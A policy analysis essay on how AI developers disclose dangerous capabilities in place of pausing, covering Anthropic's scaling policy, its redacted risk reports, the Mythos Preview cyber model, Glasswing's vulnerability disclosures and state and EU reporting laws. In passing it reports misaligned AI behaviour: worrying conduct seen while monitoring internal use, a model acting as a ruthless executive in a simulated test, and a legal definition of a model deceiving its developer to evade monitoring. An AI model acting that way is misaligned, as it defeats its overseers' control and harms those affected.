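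Some commitments to delay survived as well. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that dramatically speeds up research, and clearly no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It can end that delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither commitment covers a close race against companies with weak safeguards, which Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

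Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still current in mid-November. It adds a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment even where the policy doesn't require it. It also requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of every redaction in a public risk report and to aim to give a brief reason for each. Outside the two cases above, no finding about a model's capabilities automatically stops development or deployment.

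Anthropic soon chose to pause even though it had given up the commitment. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down. Without the commitment, outsiders can no longer tell in advance what finding would lead to a pause, and they have no promise to cite if Anthropic decides against one.

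### Whether reports become more honest

One argument for accepting disclosure in place of a pause, which has little to do with competitors, is that staff can report more honestly when a finding doesn't force the company to stop. If it does, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold feel pressure not to admit that it has. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR with the wording of its 2023 proposal before he joined Anthropic, has described this pressure first-hand.

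Pressure can bias a tester's report without making her lie. Suppose she has an ambiguous biology result, and declaring the threshold crossed would hold up a year of her colleagues' work. She can ask for one more experiment, prefer the narrower reading of the threshold, or conclude that the evidence isn't definite enough. Each choice is easy to defend. She has less reason to make any of them if her answer has no automatic consequences. Ambiguous results make this argument more plausible, because pressure has the most effect on judgements that nobody can check.

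More honest reporting does not necessarily lead to a safer outcome. Suppose that under a binding pause rule, staff admit only half of all real threshold crossings, and the company stops each time. Without the rule, they admit 90%, but the company chooses to stop in only one in ten of those cases. Outsiders would then have to act on just over half of the remaining reports for as many crossings to get a response as before. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that for disclosure to replace a pause rule, honesty has to improve a great deal and the recipients have to act fairly reliably.

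The best evidence so far concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, one way to meet it is for the pace of AI progress to double, with AI's role in the research plausibly a major reason. At double the pace, one year brings two years of progress at the baseline rate, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would improve 81-fold. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration. Meeting the threshold does not by itself force Anthropic to stop, so if the honesty argument is right, the company should be fairly frank about it.

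The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which METR had been able to read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

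Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, and its disagreement with METR was narrower than it may sound. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Still, the public version left out doubts Anthropic had written down in private. Fear of a forced stop can't explain the omission, because no such stop was in prospect. A company may also want to protect its secrets, reputation or share price, and the exchange did nothing about those motives.

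By November Anthropic was more forthcoming. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in its prospectus of October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 Anthropic added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 9 it published its assessment that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not met the threshold. The next day it declared that the company had met it, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

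This is the strongest evidence for the exchange. The nearest equivalent in version 2.2, which also counted projected progress, would have required Anthropic to have at least level 4 security, enough to stop state-backed thieves. The same admission could therefore have delayed training under the old policy, and a company in that position might easily have found reasons to wait for better data. But Anthropic made the admission in a document for investors, who can sue over a misleading prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Fear of being sued may explain this candour at least as well as the absence of a forced stop does.

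An honest company can still report a capability late because it didn't notice it in time. If Anthropic noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards, no change in incentives would have produced a timely warning. Version 3.4 allows for this by letting the company declare the threshold met based on what it expects. That makes an earlier report possible, but outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a test result. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't name the models behind its forecast, and it gives neither a size nor a date for the speed-up.

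### Who checks the reports

Researchers at GovAI object that under this arrangement the developer assesses itself, can redact what it publishes, and needs outside review only in narrow circumstances. All three objections have a clear basis in the policy.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, and they also propose changes to the thresholds. On July 8, a week before the cut-off date for the August report, Anthropic decided that its research threshold would not count as crossed if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company's reason was that the threshold is supposed to detect self-reinforcing progress, and a steady trend might simply continue. But outsiders cannot verify whether the approaching deadline influenced the change.

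The same two officials made these decisions under version 2.2, so self-grading is not new. But redaction now matters more, because the public received information in exchange for the pause. Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, and the policy does not limit it to those grounds. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much fuller study of how far AI was speeding up research at the company, the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

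Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how to automate AI research would help anyone who wanted to do it. But the public then largely has to trust METR and Anthropic that the conclusion is right. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, objects to the redactions too, but he is more concerned with what happens after the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that AI might be fully improving itself within a year, and points out that the labs could choose to stop or be stopped by others. For someone who holds that view, a better report about the acceleration is of little use unless it leads to a stop.

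Anthropic must arrange a full outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and also omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The company decides whether both conditions hold. It could therefore report a surprising skill in biology with heavy redactions and not have to arrange a review. Since April 2026, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. This is an improvement on version 3.0, provided the Trust has enough information to know when to request a review.

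Anthropic has invited more scrutiny than the policy requires, on terms that varied. It had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, the review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight.

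When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Checks like these can catch bad reasoning and internal contradictions, but they are much less likely to catch a capability that the company's own testers missed.

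Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They could see test results before anyone chooses what to report, which would address more of GovAI's complaints than a longer report could. How much this helps will depend largely on whether they can publish their findings without the company's permission.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

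Outsiders can test a company's claims about a released model, but for an unreleased one they depend on what the developer tells them, and the disclosure rules are looser. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. This deadline does not limit how long the company may take to make that determination. The requirement does not cover a model still in training unless staff are also using it.

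The rule applies only to risks from misaligned AI and automated research. If a model that only staff could use proved able to help design a biological weapon, or exceptionally good at hacking, that skill alone would not trigger an analysis or bring the model into the next regular risk report. Version 3.0 was broader and covered internal models that raised the risks behind any of its thresholds. Theft is one of the reasons METR gave for worrying about models before release. Anthropic may think that such skills mainly endanger people once customers can use the model, but that view overlooks this risk.

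Anthropic's August risk report includes notes on unreleased models, and its list of contents refers to one system only as "Model 2". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* starts from the premise that the world can't see what is happening inside AI labs. It proposes publishing figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. These figures would help outsiders judge the pace of development, but they would not reveal that a particular model had learned to do something dangerous.

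Anthropic must show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, and it relies on them to object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July, it had to share those reports with all regular-clearance staff, who now receive versions with minimal redactions. The policy also bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

In November 2026 Axios reported that employees of AI companies were warning about unreleased models. People who work with a system every day may well notice something before any formal test detects it, so their fears deserve attention. But outsiders can rarely tell which capability prompted a warning, how strong the evidence is, or how many colleagues disagree. A government would need those details to act, but an employee would probably have to break a duty of confidentiality to supply them.

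Anthropic's pause on general releases could widen this gap. The company may not publish a system card, the most detailed public account of a model's abilities, for a model it holds back. If it keeps developing and using unreleased models, the public will be safer from misuse by customers but will know less about the most capable systems.

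## Telling researchers, defenders and the public

Anthropic published a long account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was holding back. This is the best documented case so far of a developer discovering a dangerous capability, telling others about it and continuing to build. Officials, software makers, researchers and the public learned about the model in different ways, and enough time has passed to see what some of them did with the information.

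### What Anthropic withheld

Early results during training suggested that the model would be very capable in general. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it arranged a 24-hour alignment review before staff began using a model widely. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026. According to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring that internal use, so a day was evidently too short.

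Staff also found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them without help. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The model's ability to write attacks worried the company's testers more than its ability to find flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model could turn single flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete attack.

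*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) questions whether the skill was a by-product of general improvements. It suggests that explicit reinforcement learning explains the jump better than a research breakthrough or a larger initial training run. Outsiders can't easily check this. If it is true, Anthropic had more reason to expect the capability, though the danger to everyone else would have been the same.

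Before announcing the model publicly on April 7, Anthropic had discussed it with US officials, given it to outside testers, including government organisations, and let some partners use it for several weeks. That day it published a system card, 244 pages long according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, and launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to the model. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

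Anthropic paused only the model's general release, and its scaling policy did not require that pause. It continued to use the model internally and to work on the next generation. It also went ahead with a smaller, commercial release to partners, who could use the model only for cybersecurity and were to pay for it once the credits ran out. Anthropic said it aimed to let customers use "Mythos-class" models at scale once it had built safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

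On June 9, Anthropic released its next Mythos model, Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The company also widened Glasswing that month. Anthropic had initially chosen its partners, but in October it opened a three-tier access programme through which qualifying security teams can apply to use models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block cyber requests. It released Mythos 5.2 in November.

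Independent testers largely confirmed the warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models and could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure about the model's effect on finding flaws. Companies found many more flaws after April, but they were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found the same flaws.

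### The practice it borrows from

Glasswing borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a long-standing practice among security researchers. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, gives them a fixed time to do so, and publishes the details once a fix exists or the time runs out. The delay protects users while the flaw is unfixed, and the deadline makes it harder for the software's maker to ignore the report.

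Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies coordinated disclosure to flaws that the company's models find. Makers currently get 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw. For reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if a flaw is of critical or high severity and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch comes out. A maker who is making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target drops to seven days. Full technical details usually follow 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

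Anthropic also posts a hash of each report, a string of characters computed from the text, before it reveals the report. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that once the report is public, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A developer could do the same with a dangerous test result. By posting a hash on the day of the test, it could later prove when it knew about a capability without telling attackers anything in the meantime.

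Anthropic follows established practice when it discloses individual flaws. METR extends that practice to capabilities, which makes sense in that defenders benefit from hearing first, but capabilities can't be repaired the same way. A patch removes a flaw, and the danger passes once enough users have installed it, whereas nobody who heard about Mythos Preview could remove its skill. They could only fix flaws one at a time, without knowing how many remained, while the skill stayed in the weights and later models improved on it.

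Anthropic was also in a different position from a researcher who finds a flaw in another company's browser. The researcher can't repair the browser, so they tell the company that can. Anthropic had built the model it was warning people about and could have switched it off, whereas the organisations it told could only protect themselves. A researcher can also give a slow software maker another two weeks, but Anthropic had no control over when a competitor's model would gain the same abilities.

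### What defenders fixed

The best figures are for open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. In May, Coopersmith (2026) shared Anthropic's first public totals with a mailing list for security specialists in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
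| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived. The problem is probably somewhat smaller than this suggests, because some reports are recent and others will turn out to be mistaken. But a patch protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic does not know how many have.

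Critics usually cite a lower number. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that 217 flaws were marked as fixed and that Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. The count of 217 comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which also found that only 15 entries had gained the "fixed" label since early September. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why the two figures differ. The 217 are entries labeled "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied. The larger number is a better measure of how much software has become safer, but about seven in eight reported flaws still had no known fix after seven months.

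Both the companies that report software flaws and the maintainers who receive the reports have too few people to handle them. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that the company lacks the staff to check the rest. Anthropic therefore let maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. By early October, it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk.

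This moves work to maintainers, who have the least time for it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still to be assessed. That is much worse than the 94% that outside firms confirmed, although curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world and presumably has few serious flaws left to find. Maintainers also have to correct the models' severity ratings. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while the maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because so many were arriving from all sources that its volunteers no longer had time to handle them confidentially.

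Large companies seem to have done better, though outsiders can't see most of what they fixed in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. These organisations have security teams, and Glasswing gave many of them the model and money to run it. A warning alone that such a model existed would have helped them much less.

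The open-source figures also provide a rough check on the toy model of disclosure, in which a recipient acts with probability *q* and removes a share *e* of the harm. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so *q* was high, at roughly 0.7, but they had patched only 12% of all the reported flaws. In the toy model's pessimistic example, *q* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, so disclosure removes 15% of the later harm. Glasswing's record in open-source software is slightly worse than that if every flaw matters equally, but better if maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws first, as they probably tried to.

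Attackers have not made much use of the flaws so far. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks using only two. Fixes may have arrived in time, or the flaws may not be very useful to criminals. VulnCheck favours the second explanation and suspects that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. As Cornelißen points out, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to write provocatively but doesn't make its counts wrong.

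### How long the head start lasts

An early warning helps defenders only until attackers get the same capability. Attackers may get it most easily from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove such a model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

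In July, AISI estimated this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's testing centre found a similar gap. It judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June, to be about as good at cyber tasks as a model Anthropic had released in February (CAISI, 2026). On October 16, the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months.

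If that lag applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent was due between early October and early November 2026. By then maintainers had fixed about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The head start may be longer for Mythos Preview because it was far ahead of the trend, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will soon match April's jumps. But at their present pace, open-source maintainers would need a lag of several years to finish fixing the flaws.

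Z.ai's next model shows how hard it is to tell when the gap has closed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, announced in August, scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test and beat the latest models available from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Epoch AI thinks CyberGym can barely distinguish the best models anymore, because they all score close to the maximum. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months.

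Anthropic could not have extended defenders' head start much by holding Mythos Preview back for longer, because the head start ends when other developers catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made a large jump in the same month, though smaller than Mythos Preview's. Only a coordinated pause that included the developers of open-weight models would have given defenders more time against all attackers.

### What a warning gives away

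Disclosure can also shorten the head start. In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished several kinds, including hazards from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from a general idea without the details, and from merely drawing attention to something people could already have known.

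Anthropic was careful with the details, describing flaws that software makers had already patched and posting only hashes for many of the others. But the announcement still showed every competitor that a general-purpose model could reach this level, and that better coding skills might be enough to get there. That helps developers decide what to invest in. Criminals and intelligence agencies also learned what to look for in the next open-weight model.

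It is uncertain whether the announcement sped anyone up. Z.ai titled its August announcement "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", as noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) records, and attributed every improvement to further training of the same base model. Axios describes Chinese developers as deliberately tuning their open models for cyber tasks while some American labs slow down. The timing and wording would fit a company that had studied Anthropic's success, but they would fit equally well if Z.ai had been working on better coding all along, as every developer was.

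The lag is slightly better evidence. If news of Mythos Preview had greatly accelerated the developers of open models, they should have moved closer to the frontier afterwards. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in October was no shorter than AISI's in July. The two used different tests, and a boost from the April news might take more than six months to appear, so this rules out only a large and quick effect. It seems likely that rivals would have learned the main lesson anyway as soon as Anthropic or OpenAI sold a comparable model.

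Publishing the fixes themselves is much more clearly hazardous. A patch shows an attacker where the flaw was, and Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, call it a roadmap to the bug. Criminals have long used patches to attack people who are slow to update, and the new models make this faster. Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users.

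Anthropic's shorter deadlines make more sense in this light, because a flaw left unrepaired for 90 days gives someone else's model that long to find it. But if maintainers keep fixing so few of the reported flaws, a 30-day limit will make many details public while the software is still vulnerable. Anthropic will probably have to adjust its deadlines and limit its reports to a pace that maintainers can sustain, both of which the policy allows.

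The risk of helping attackers is a reason to choose recipients carefully, but it does not by itself favour silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that private recipients can fix 100 important flaws a month and have seven months before attackers catch up, so they fix 700. A public announcement brings in more defenders, who together fix 150 a month, but it also spurs on rivals, which could shorten the head start. The announcement is still worthwhile unless it shortens the head start by more than about 2.3 months, since fixing 150 a month for the remaining 4.7 months also makes about 700. If the company tells nobody, the head start stays at seven months, but nobody uses it to fix the flaws.

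An announcement can also lead other developers to be more cautious. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for extra security checks and limited its most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*. This resembles Anthropic's approach on a smaller scale. Two weeks gives defenders little time, but it is more than a competitor with no interest in safety would have given them.

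### The public as a recipient

The public received more pages than researchers or defenders did but was the least able to act on them. In the system card, Anthropic said that catastrophic risks from its models remained low, but admitted that oversights it discovered late in testing might have led it to underestimate the model. It also said it was alarmed that the world seemed to be heading quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

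Most people probably learned of this document through the news. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) compared it to a thriller and opened its list with a simulated business in which the model acted as a ruthless executive. The anecdote was accurate and easy to remember, but it had little to do with why Anthropic was withholding the model. By June, governments were also issuing warnings. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said the world was only months away from AI that would dramatically accelerate cyber threats.

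An ordinary reader can do little about such a warning except install updates promptly. This helps because models can now quickly use a published patch to work out how to attack computers that haven't installed it. But ordinary readers can't update the computers that a hospital runs. For most of the danger, the public can only try to influence those with the power to act, through customers, investors, specialists or voters.

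Public opinion on this question is also hard to measure. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast might be content if developers shared their findings and helped defenders, or might want them to stop whatever they share. To find out which, the pollster would have to describe a case like Mythos Preview and ask people to choose between continuing development with disclosure, pausing development, and both pausing and disclosing. The pollster would also have to say whether competitors would carry on, because that could reasonably change someone's answer. Even if a majority approved, that would not mean each person had consented to the risk.

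Customers had little leverage over Mythos Preview. The public couldn't buy it, so people could have boycotted only Anthropic's other products. The organisations that did have access were mainly software and security companies, which had good reason to want more of it. Investors may also encourage development. Z.ai's share price rose by more than 2,000% between its listing in January and late June, partly because GLM-5.2 came closer to matching the leading American models. It fell 3.6% on the day the company announced GLM-5.3, but nothing suggests that concern about hacking was the reason.

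Specialists have had more effect on the debate, because Anthropic published figures that they could check. VulnCheck's researcher compared his own list of the flaws with the company's ledger, and curl's maintainer reported publicly on the quality of what he received. Anthropic also lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported flaws were duplicates of others it had found. Such scrutiny can correct a company's claims about how well disclosure is working, but it gives critics no say over whether the company trains or releases the next model.

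Voters could have such a say through legislation, but passing a law usually takes far longer than six or seven months, so public alarm about Mythos Preview was unlikely to change what happened to that model. It could still influence the rules for later models if officials respond to it and have the authority to make a developer wait.

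## Telling governments

Unlike researchers, software makers and the public, a government may be able to make a developer wait. Whether it can stop a developer that has found a surprising capability depends largely on what the law requires developers to report and when it allows the government to step in. Legislators mostly wrote reporting rules with accidents in mind, so the rules may not cover a dangerous skill that hasn't hurt anyone yet. And if the government can only block a model's release, it will act too late when the danger arises in training or from use by the company's own staff.

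| Recipient | What a developer tells it, and when | Does this cover a capability that has caused no incident? | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk about every three months | Partly, through the summaries | Seek fines; no power to stop training, internal use or release |
| New York (from January 1, 2027) | Incidents within 72 hours; similar summaries | Partly, through the summaries | Seek fines and add reporting rules; no power to stop a model |
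| European Union | Notice of the largest models; a model report by release; serious incidents without undue delay | Yes for models going on the EU market; unclear for others | Test a model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine; reach over training and internal use uncertain |
| US federal government | Voluntary access, up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Yes, but only for cyber skills | Test a model and help choose early users; no licensing power |
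| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary access, with no deadline | Yes, if the developer chooses to share it | Test, advise and publish; no legal power |

None of these governments has a clear legal power to stop a company from training a model because of what the model can do.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

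AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, defines an incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe listed in the law. The other kind, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that discovers in testing that its model is highly skilled at hacking therefore has no incident to report. This is odd, because one of the legislature's stated reasons for incident reports was to help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge.

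The state may still learn of such a capability through another channel. Large developers must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. But the definition of "catastrophic" is also demanding. The model would have to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely supervised a model while it attacked a chain of hospitals, the attack might fall outside the definition however much damage it did.

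The law also doesn't require anyone to read the summaries, so an official who left one unopened, like the agency in the hospital example, wouldn't violate the statute. The Office must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. For the summaries, it only has to provide a confidential way to submit them and limit who has access.

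A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new model. Under the law, giving a model to selected partners for their use counts as deployment, so this duty probably applied when Project Glasswing began. But if the summary appears on the day of release, officials have no time to object. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill also sets no particular standards for what these disclosures contain.

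California regulates some of what happens inside a company. A developer's published safety framework must describe its risk assessments and safeguards for extensive internal use as well as for release, and explain why it thinks they are adequate (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The developer must follow its framework, so a promise to pause in the framework becomes legally enforceable. However, the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law could therefore punish a company for quietly ignoring a promise to pause, but not for openly withdrawing it, as Anthropic did in February.

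Only the attorney general can sue for a fine, which is capped at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it, so delaying a major release could easily cost more. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state also has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

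The whistleblower rules are more useful than the incident rules for disclosing surprising capabilities, because they don't require an incident. An employee whose job includes assessing these risks may give the details to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The company may not punish the employee for this or use a contract, including a confidentiality agreement, to prevent it. The employee must still judge whether the danger is serious enough to qualify.

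New York's legislature first approved a stronger law in June 2025. That version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act in December but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole text with one much closer to California's, substituting a duty to report on dangerous models for the duty to hold them back. Anthropic had made a similar change to its own policy about a month earlier.

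The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, improves on California's reporting rules in several ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it occurred. A developer also needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send summaries of internal-use risk less often than every three months. That office can share the summaries with other agencies and add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could perhaps require reports of dangerous capabilities without a new law. Fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

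One provision bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people. It doesn't cover what the model can do, and the office has no power to reject it on the grounds that the model is dangerous. A company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day.

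Neither state treats a report as a replacement for other precautions. Under both laws, developers must meet the reporting duties in addition to any duties they have under other laws.

### What the European Union can demand

The EU has much more power over release. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that they are developing one of the most advanced models. The size of the training run normally triggers this notice, so the Commission should hear about a model before anyone knows what it can do. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic (EU-wide) risks from a model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

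A serious incident involves harm, such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a newly discovered skill doesn't count as one. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply, partly closes this gap. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These companies promise to send the Commission a report on each model by the time of release, covering its risks, how they use it internally and how they plan to develop it over the next six months. After a serious incident, they have between two and 15 days to file an initial report, depending on the harm.

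The Code also contains a commitment very close to a conditional pause. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This commitment covers training and doesn't depend on an incident. Its weakness is that developers judge the risks themselves and may do so in their own favour, as they may under their own safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

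These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its AI Office can now demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary (European Commission, *Article 92*). This gives it a considerable advantage over California's emergency office, which has to rely on what the company sends.

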